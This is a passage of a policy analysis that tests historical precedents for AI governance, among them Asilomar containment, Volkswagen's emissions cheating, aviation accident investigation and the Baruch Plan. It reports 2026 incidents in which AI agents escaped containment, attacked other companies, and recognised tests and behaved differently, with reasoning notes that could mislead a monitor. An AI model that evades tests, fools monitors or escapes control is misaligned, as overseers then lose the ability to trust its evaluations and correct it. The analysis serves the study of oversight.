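|---|---|---|
| Researchers sorted experiments by estimated risk | People can make a rough estimate beforehand | Holds in part |
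| Barriers kept the organisms in during testing | The contained thing does not look for a way out | Failed for some agents in July 2026 |
| Tests showed how the organisms would behave outside | The contained thing does not behave differently because it is being tested | Doubtful, and hard to confirm |
| The NIH loosened its rules and could have tightened them again | People can restore the precautions | Holds for models on a company's servers; fails once people have downloaded the weights |

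The advice to start with strict precautions and then match them to the risk still applies to AI, and the case for it is stronger when agents look for ways to escape. But relaxing the precautions should require a different kind of evidence. As of December 2026, good behaviour in a test should count as weak evidence if the model might have recognised the test.

Limits on what a system can do are more promising, because they don't depend on the system behaving well. They resemble Asilomar's disarmed bacteria. For example, developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tried this on models that work with proteins and found it effective, but further training by somebody else may undo it. Järviniemi and colleagues also want test environments that would prevent harm even if a model attempted it.

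The Institute for Security and Technology wants pre-release tests to continue but would put more weight on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. This would provide evidence from real work if each stage lasted long enough for problems to appear. It would also expose some people to a system before anyone knew it was safe, which the biologists at Asilomar were trying to avoid.

The original lesson would apply again if researchers could show, perhaps by examining a model's internal workings, that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. If models learned to keep their suspicions of being tested out of their notes, testers would lose their best way of noticing the problem.

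### Precedents that share part of the feature

People have long had to control things that adapt to them or act differently when watched. Four examples share some of the three features:

| Precedent | Selects actions toward a goal | Adjusts to obstacles | Responds to observation | Possible lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes that evolve resistance | No | As a population, over generations | No | Use several controls at once and keep watching after they succeed |
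| Domestic animals | Yes | Yes, in simple ways | Yes | Make the keeper answer for the harm |
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limit access and divide sensitive tasks |
| Corporations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Check conduct in ordinary use |

Resistant microbes show that a control can fail without anything intending to defeat it. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because few bacteria resist all of them. Training could similarly favour AI models that recognise tests if developers penalised bad conduct only when a test caught it. Combining controls, as doctors combine drugs, relies on the controls failing independently. If one ability, such as recognising a test, defeats several of them, adding more will help less than it seems.

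Domestic animals are a closer precedent. In experiments by Josep Call and colleagues in 2003, dogs took forbidden food less often when a person was watching. The law mostly holds keepers responsible for their animals, so no one has to decide what the animal intended. In English common law, the keeper of a wild animal was liable for harm even without negligence, while the keeper of a tame one was generally liable only if they knew it was dangerous. Keeper liability could transfer to companies that run AI agents, but it would be difficult to apply to a published model, which may have thousands of keepers. Fences and leads transfer less well, since AI agents, unlike dogs, might study a restraint and tell other agents how it works.

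Employers have ways to limit fraud without watching employees all the time. American bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave, because many frauds need daily attention and are discovered when someone else does the work. Banks also require two people to approve large payments. That rule works because two employees rarely want to commit the same fraud, and each risks punishment. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents built on the same few models may not be independent in this way. An auditor could keep the lesson about limiting access but should doubt any scheme in which copies of one model check each other.

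Volkswagen's emissions cheating is the closest match to the hidden condition. In 2015 the company admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise a laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring cars on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its rules. The lesson for AI is to measure systems in ordinary use, in ways they can't easily distinguish from the rest of their work. The comparison is weakened because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the instructions to cheat, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model can respond to signs of a test without anyone writing such an instruction.

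### Ordinary engineering or a new kind of actor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs can keep AI under control. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors in it. They expect companies to have good reasons not to give important tasks to systems that haven't proved reliable. They accept that a model might behave well in tests and badly later, but they treat this as an engineering problem and note that defenders can inspect a model's internal workings.

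The July incidents partly support them. UK AISI ran its test under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. OpenAI's agents used a channel that better isolation could have closed. Anthropic, assessing similar incidents of its own, argues that such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Järviniemi and colleagues could work out what had happened only because they could read the model's notes.

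Those notes are a less reliable advantage than they seem. In the AISI incident, they often contained invalid reasons for treating the target as simulated, and a monitor that accepted those reasons would have let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed one of Anthropic's incidents for this reason.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, says OpenAI is wrong to see its problem as "mostly prosaic." Engineers who repair a bridge don't have to consider whether the bridge is adapting to their inspection.

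Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further, proposing that institutions treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. They think comparisons with products or platforms hide the power that these systems exercise. They also doubt that listing differences is enough, because "cataloging differences does not yield a workable model" of how to govern AI. That is a fair criticism of a list, but an audit is meant only to test whether a precedent's lesson applies. Their own argument would benefit from a sharper definition of which systems count. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans. A fixed scoring formula can do both, and so have great power over people without adjusting to anything. Rules about such power may be a good idea, but they don't address systems that recognise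 when they are being tested.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans would lead readers to expect. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their best-known critics published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

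*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests that ordinary governance is working if audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and not working if harm grows faster than oversight. The AISI figures don't yet show which side is right. Attacks became more common as OpenAI's models grew more capable, but much rarer in Anthropic's newest models, which are also the most likely to suspect a test. Records of what agents do in monitored everyday work would be better evidence than another simulation.

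## Speed and the precedent of aviation safety

People who want AI companies to report and investigate their failures often cite aviation. Investigators study serious accidents, manufacturers and regulators act on the findings, and flying has become far safer over the decades. Advocates conclude that incident reporting and investigation make a technology steadily safer. Barkett and colleagues rely on this conclusion when they recommend an AI counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Critics often object that AI moves too fast for this to work, but "fast" can mean several things.

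### Three meanings of speed

Capability growth is how quickly the best systems improve. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of general ability had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

Spread is how quickly a new system reaches its users. Airlines wait years for new aircraft, and AirInsight, citing industry figures, puts the order backlog at nearly 12 years of production. A new AI model can reach everyone who uses a company's service on the day of its release. Makrehchi considers this speed the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, and says that safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours.

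The third kind of speed is how fast a system acts once it is running. It matters for lessons that depend on somebody stepping in, such as a pilot taking over from the autopilot. If an AI agent takes hundreds of steps an hour, nobody can approve each one.

A rule aimed at one kind of speed may not affect the others. For example, a company could make its agents pause for approval and still release a new model every month.

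None of these speeds is too fast in itself. Yearly changes in a technology would cause little trouble if its regulators could learn what they needed in a week. For most lessons about governance, what matters is a ratio:

R = L / T

L is the time institutions need to learn from a failure and act on it, and T is the time before the technology changes so much that what they learned no longer applies. The lessons arrive in time to be useful if the ratio R = L/T is well below 1, but too late if R is above 1. Capability growth mostly affects T. Spread and the pace of action mostly affect how much harm a fault can do before anyone has learned from it.

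### How aviation learns from accidents

The aviation mechanism has five steps:

1. Somebody reports an accident or a near miss.
2. Investigators gather the evidence.
3. They establish the probable cause.
4. The manufacturer changes the design, or the regulator changes a rule.
5. Airlines apply the change across a fleet that stays in service for decades.

According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. It handles about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, partly by making other organisations and companies formal parties to its investigations. It looks only for causes and leaves crimes to the police. Its staff then press regulators, manufacturers and others to adopt its safety recommendations.

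Changing a design can take longer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says certifying a new type of aircraft takes between five and nine years, and a modified one typically three to five. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows five years for a large aircraft and can extend that, according to its *Aircraft certification*. Some projects take longer still. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* mentions three long-delayed Boeing types and reports that the FAA wants to cut the time and cost of approval.

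The changes remain useful because aircraft last so long. Travel News' *5 000-aircraft gap keeps fares high* cites a record average fleet age of 15.2 years from IATA, the airlines' trade association. In 2023 IATA found some regional turboprops still flying after more than 50 years. Part of the recent ageing is unplanned because, according to IATA, manufacturers can't deliver replacements fast enough.

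According to MIT News, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that the risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold improvement over about 47 years, with the risk halving roughly every nine years. Fortune (2025) reports that the rate of improvement did not slow even as the remaining risk became very small.

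It is less clear how much of this came from investigations. The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) lists lessons from investigations as one influence on safety standards, alongside public concern and new technology. An auditor should therefore mark the claim that investigations made flying safer as well supported, and the claim that they were enough on their own as presumed.

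### One ratio for each field

For aviation, the midpoint of the NTSB's target gives a learning time of 18 months. To estimate T, suppose that the fleet stays the same size. The average aircraft then has about as many years of service ahead of it as behind it, which is about 15:

R = 1.5 years / 15 years = 0.1

Allowing another four years to certify a redesigned aircraft raises the ratio to about 0.37. IATA's 2023 figure for average fleet age is lower, at 11.6 years, and using it gives a ratio of 0.47. All of these ratios are well below 1.

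For AI, the interval between major releases is a rough stand-in for T. OpenAI's releases over one year give an example. The last date comes from a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a forum thread:

| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 133 |

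The average is 124 days. If an AI investigation took as long as an aviation one, the ratio would be:

R = 548 days / 124 days ≈ 4.4

The findings would arrive about four major releases after the failure. By then, at the rate Epoch AI measured, the best score would have risen by 21 points, nearly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Which releases count as major is a judgement, and including smaller updates would push the ratio higher. But some of what is learned from one release still applies to the next. After the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, for example, checking that tasks are possible and closing channels between agents would be sensible with the next model too. A measured rate of bad behaviour, however, may be out of date as soon as the model's successor appears. T is therefore longer for lessons about how companies test and supervise their models than for facts about a particular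 model.

Even in aviation, a low ratio does not guarantee that the lesson comes before the next accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, but the investigation was still under way when a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Nor does a long approval process necessarily find the fault. The FAA had spent about five years certifying the aircraft, and its staff had flight-tested MCAS, the software involved in both crashes.

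### What favours AI

Software is much easier to change than aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it for every user within days. Investigators can also replay some AI failures, as UK AISI did with the Mythos 5 incident, whereas nobody can fly a crashed aircraft again with one detail changed. These replays are less reliable if the model suspects that it is in a test.

AI investigations can also be much quicker. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the attacks by OpenAI's agents on other companies to July 2026. METR published its findings on 26 August, at most eight weeks later, which gives a ratio of no more than 0.45.

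The figure is too favorable because it leaves out the delay before anyone outside OpenAI knew there was something to investigate. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who campaign against building superintelligence, say that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and that OpenAI gave its public account only at the end of July. If the count starts in May, the ratio is between 0.7 and 0.9. The figure also covers only the time to find a cause, not the time to confirm that a repair worked. Still, in this comparison, most of the difference between 4.4 and a ratio below 1 comes from how long the investigation takes, which people can change.

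A developer can't impose repairs on models that people have already downloaded. Reporting can't be imposed on everyone who runs an open-weight model either, because nobody has a list of them, whereas regulators know who operates each airliner.

Recent papers that borrow from aviation describe the limits of their evidence. Ansari draws on aviation safety reporting, and on the monitoring of medicines and bank transactions, for ways to govern models in use. The evidence behind Ansari's ratings of twenty methods comes from large commercial providers and doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers. A second person re-rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly with Ansari on five, but Ansari warns against reading much into such a small sample.

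Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, say that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting make information more dependable in aviation and clinical trials than private incentives would. They built a simulation of AI companies, testers, customers, investors, journalists and a regulator, and used it to examine whether keeping test questions secret makes scores better reflect what customers experience. It usually did, but on a few tests it made the mismatch worse. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast, and the experiment provides no evidence that aviation-style investigations would make AI safer.

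### Proposals that would change the ratio

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took the FAA as a model in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wants independent testing of the most powerful models, a government power to block their release, and prompt reporting of serious incidents. He also complains that AI can be transformed in the several years Congress may need to act. Copying the FAA's timelines would make this worse, since five years is about fifteen releases at OpenAI's pace. Amodei doesn't propose that, and checks before release could still be useful if they took weeks.

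Amodei adds that the comparison with aircraft may stop fitting, perhaps soon, if AI becomes a threat to humanity as a whole. Aviation could learn from crashes only because each one left people elsewhere who could investigate it and keep flying, a condition nobody had to state. If a single failure could be catastrophic on a global scale, learning from failures would be the wrong method, whatever the ratio.

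In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower growth in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. This would lengthen T in the ratio. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he turned the idea into five principles for legislation. One addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily adopt a 14-day version and may extend it over time.

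Many critics think the wait is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei's September essay hoped for an extra year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use modelling by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also describes the uncertainty as high.

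Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks 14 days is like slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's principles as a minimum but doubts that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

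Other critics object to the kind of regulation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His objection has some force against mandatory audits but less against the wait, which would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

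Sacks would rather rely on product liability to discipline the industry, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Lawsuits can also take years, so relying on them would make L longer.

A wait that bound only American companies would use up some of their lead over China. The forum reply that dates GPT-5.5 Pro also points out that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a score on 23 October that GPT-5.5 Pro had passed six months earlier, on 23 April. A delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of that lead. Raschka estimates the lead over the same model at 93 days, and the delay would use up all of that. Abu Baker thinks American companies could safely slow down for about a month on their own. Lifland thinks that making the risk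 very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China.

The wait would also do little to lower the ratio. Even if every release came 60 to 90 days later, R for an 18-month investigation would fall only from 4.4 to between 2.6 and 3.0. The stronger case for the proposal is that it would guarantee time for inspection. If the problem appeared early enough, an investigation as quick as METR's would fit into 60 days but not into 14. That gives Anthropic a reason to lengthen its voluntary wait even if the critics are right that the wait adds little time overall.

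### Which parts of the lesson survive

On the facts of December 2026, the parts of the aviation lesson fare differently:

| Part of the lesson | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report failures promptly | Keep | Late reports lengthen L in both fields |
| Investigate independently and publish the causes | Amend | The work has to take weeks, not one or two years |
| Approve designs before use | Amend | Only short checks finish before the next release |
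| Apply each repair to everything in service | Keep for models on company servers; drop for downloaded ones | Nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| The technology becomes steadily safer | Leave undecided | Each generation may bring new faults |

Steady improvement is the hardest part of the aviation precedent to carry over to AI. An airliner built today has much in common with one built twenty years ago, so lessons from old accidents accumulate. AI would show the same pattern if each generation of models kept the fixes made to the previous one and introduced few new faults. To test this, researchers would need a measure like Barnett and Reig Torra's deaths per boarding, such as serious incidents per million agent tasks, counted the same way for several generations. Companies would have to publish how many tasks their agents perform and how many go wrong.

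## Private leadership and the precedent of the Baruch Plan

An AI slowdown lasting years would probably require an agreement between the United States and China. The best-known attempt at a similar agreement is the Baruch Plan of June 1946, in which the United States offered to put its atomic bombs and the plants that made them under international control. The Soviet Union refused. The US government owned the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI, yet people who want a comparable offer on AI usually assume the government would make it.

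Private leadership can mean several things, which four questions help to separate:

- Who pays for the work?
- Who owns the results?
- Who employs the experts?
- Who decides on release, meaning whether anyone outside gets to use the technology?

The answers can differ within a single project. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project and owned the bombs, and the president decided on their use. But many of the experts worked for contractors. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford.

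### The plan and its failure

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare an American proposal, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the committee's report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reconstructs what followed.

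The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March, assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages. Other scientists criticised the report for relying on denaturing, which was speculative and never worked as hoped.

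President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch made it tougher and friendlier to business:

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in its own account, contrasts this with the original report, which relied on openness and cooperation.
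- Private companies would mine and refine uranium.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators.

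The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, shared this concern. He thought the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything. Soviet officials also expected America and its allies to dominate any international authority, and worried that inspectors might find targets for an American attack.

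In December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed five years later (*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, 2026). The essay suggests limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than an international monopoly.

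Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the Baruch Plan to fail. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials saw little need to compromise because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually estimated twenty years. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

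### Zaidi and Dafoe's list of differences

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine main lessons from this history. For example, radical proposals can win serious support, secrecy distorts decisions, and workable control is hard to agree on even when the politics are favourable. They also list eleven differences between the nuclear case and AI, but they keep the list apart from the lessons. The matching in this table is therefore not theirs, and a few entries concern assumptions behind the 1946 plans instead of one of the nine lessons:

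| Difference | Lesson or assumption it touches | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop AI, while states developed the bomb | A leading state can trade its lead for control | Weakens |
| AI research is more open | Secrecy distorts decisions | Weakens, but less than in 2021 |
| AI is already in wide economic use | One authority can take over all the dangerous work | Weakens |
| AI's dangers are harder to picture | Radical proposals can win support | Weakens, but less since the incidents of July 2026 |
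| AI accidents are harder to manage | Dangerous work is safe in trusted hands | Weakens |
| AI is harder to verify | Workable control is hard to agree on | Strengthens |
| AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau | Rivals can settle for parity | Weakens |
| The bomb arrived at the end of a terrible war | Radical proposals can win support | Weakens |
| The world had seen Hiroshima | Public opinion can push governments towards control | Weakens |
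| The superpowers' interests conflicted more than those of today's great powers | Workable control is hard to agree on | Weakens, if relations really are better |
| The great powers knew less about each other | Officials misjudge their rivals | Weakens |

The entry on secrecy is the most dated, but its lesson still applies. In January 1946 one group of American military planners assumed the country had 196 atomic bombs, when it had about seven. Groves won arguments about the Soviet programme partly because he had information his opponents could not see. AI research was fairly open when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote, but the leading companies now keep much of their best work private. A company advising the government on the size of its own lead could be in the same position as Groves.

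The entry on strategic value has no bearing on why the Baruch Plan failed. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had that ability in 1946. This difference from AI matters more for lessons from later arms treaties.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the episode is a single case, and one large shock could have changed it, so they advise learning from how people made decisions rather than relying mainly on the outcome. They also note that historians know much less about the Soviet side, so any account of why Stalin refused is less certain than the account of what Baruch wanted.

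### Offering a lead in exchange for control

The lesson that depends most on state ownership is that a leading state can offer its lead in exchange for international control. The precedent supports only part of this lesson, because the United States made the offer but no exchange took place. The government did have something to offer, because it owned the bombs and could close the plants. Groves was also trying to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of output.

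The answers to the four questions are different for AI. Companies pay for most of the work. Zaidi and Dafoe cite an estimate that the Manhattan Project cost about $48 billion in 2011 dollars, or roughly $70 billion in 2025 prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI, and planned to spend considerably more in 2026. Government contracts are small by comparison. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is at most $800 million in total, or 0.2 per cent of that $400 billion. Companies also own the models and employ most of the people who know how to build them.

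It is much less clear who decides on release. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

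Within days, the government used another power. *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both on 12 June. Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

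In August, the administration finished a framework for testing new models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Companies formally decide whether to release their models, but the government showed in June that it could stop them.

The US government could offer to restrict its AI companies if China did the same, though limiting training might require different legal powers from limiting foreign access. But it would have to buy or seize the companies' models and methods before it could offer to give them away. China's government would face a similar problem, since companies lead AI development there too.

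As of December 2026, the amended lesson is that a leading state can offer to restrain its developers but cannot hand over a lead it doesn't own. A law giving the government control of the leading models would be a reason to restore the original lesson. If courts ruled that the government could not restrict releases, even the amended lesson would lose much of its support.

### Offers that lock in an advantage

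Another lesson from 1946 is that a country will refuse an offer if it thinks the terms lock in the other side's advantage. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its mines and plants early, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have been worse off. Stalin also believed that his scientists could catch up, so the Soviet Union seemed to have little to lose by refusing.

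Soviet officials would have had the same complaint if DuPont had owned the bombs. Private leadership is therefore irrelevant to this lesson, even though it undermines the lesson about trading a lead.

Stalin might have refused a fairer plan too, which weakens the evidence from 1946. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a counterexample, because most of the world accepted terms that left five countries with the bomb. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But most of the countries that signed were not trying to build a bomb, and many had American or Soviet protection. The lesson should therefore be limited to rivals that expect to catch up, which are likely to refuse terms that keep them behind.

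China fits that description. Its best models are months behind the leading American ones, so a freeze at today's levels could look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. Trump's remark that "whoever wins with AI wins", reported in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), would hardly reassure Chinese negotiators about American motives.

The US and China have so far agreed on things that don't require either to give up its position. At their September summit, Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These agreements support the lesson only weakly, because negotiators often start with whatever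 is easiest.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, instead attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would be best for humanity. The Soviet Union objected to both the loss of sovereignty and the American lead, and a single case is not enough to tell which mattered more. If sovereignty was the obstacle, negotiators should limit the powers of any international body or make them easier to accept, but if it was the American lead, they should let the other side catch up.

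AI Futures' *AI 2040* takes the second approach. Under its "Plan A", humanity would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. China could not easily complain that such a plan locked it into second place. But the US government would have to make American companies publish research they had paid for, which would require far more power over them than the government has used so far.

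The lesson should be kept in its narrower form. It would need revising if China had a realistic chance of catching up but still accepted a limit that left it behind.

### Encryption as a precedent with private leadership

An auditor who worries about private leadership could look for a precedent that has it. The obvious candidate is the American attempt to control exports of encryption, one of the four technologies in Vermeer's comparison. The table below answers the four questions for all three cases:

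| | The bomb, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Government | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| Who owns the results? | Government | Companies, and the public for published methods | Companies, except for published models |
| Who employs the experts? | Government and its contractors | Companies, universities and intelligence agencies | Mostly companies |
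| Who decides on release? | Government | Companies at home, government for exports | Companies, but the government has intervened |

Netscape sold a version of its early web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. Searching for a 128-bit key would take up to 2⁸⁸ times as long, so foreign customers could see that they were getting a much worse product.

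The government also tried to negotiate internationally. It wanted companies to build in "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority obtain the keys to encrypted messages. From 1996 it let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to develop key recovery, and it sent an envoy, David Aaron, to persuade other governments to adopt the idea. In 1997 the world's richer countries agreed on guidelines that left each government free to decide whether to adopt it. In 1998 the United States and 32 other countries agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits, but the American government gave up most of its restrictions just over a year later.

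Unlike the Baruch Plan, this history shows that when companies lead, a government that offers to restrain them has to bargain with them as well as with other countries. AI companies would probably resist a limit that applied only to them, as American software companies did. However, some heads of AI companies have asked for limits on their own companies, which encryption companies had no reason to do.

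Encryption fits AI better on the first two questions, but a few programmers could write a strong encryption product, whereas a leading AI model takes enormous investment. Officials also feared mainly that encryption would let criminals and foreign governments keep secrets, and nobody thought the software itself might escape control. The history of encryption is therefore the better guide to how companies respond to controls. The Baruch Plan remains more useful for understanding how a rival government might respond to an offer involving a technology that both sides think could decide a war.

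The Commerce Department's June 2026 order resembles the encryption controls in that both restricted foreigners' access to a private product. But unlike the publishers of encryption software, Anthropic could withdraw its product, because the models ran on its own servers.

### If governments took over

Private leadership of AI could end. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some kind of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. If that happened, this difference between AI and the bomb would largely disappear, and the original lesson about trading a lead would be worth reconsidering.

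Recent proposals for public ownership are much more modest. In July 2026 Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give American public funds 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Asked in October whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A 5 per cent stake would entitle the public to a share of the profits, but it would not normally let the government decide what the companies build, release or offer to China.

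A full government takeover of AI companies would be legally difficult without Congress. When Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law authorising a takeover, but it could not force researchers to stay. The government might not need to employ them directly, as it used contractors for the Manhattan Project. It would also be taking over companies with investors and customers around the world, whereas the bomb programme had belonged to the government from the start.

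Even a successful takeover could make an agreement harder to reach. The US government would then hold the lead and could offer to give it up. But China's leaders might see a government AI programme as preparation for war and speed up their own. They would also have more reason to suspect that any American offer was meant to keep them behind.

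## Whether listing differences improves judgement

No published study seems to have tested whether people who audit a precedent for AI reach better conclusions than people who don't. Qadri and colleagues did not test their framework with users. Hatz found that works on the nuclear analogy often discuss important differences from AI, but nobody has checked whether those works gave better advice. In many cases nobody can check yet, because no government has tried what the works recommend.

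The nearest evidence comes from psychologists, forecasters and intelligence agencies, who have tested several related techniques with mixed results.

### Forecasts from analogies

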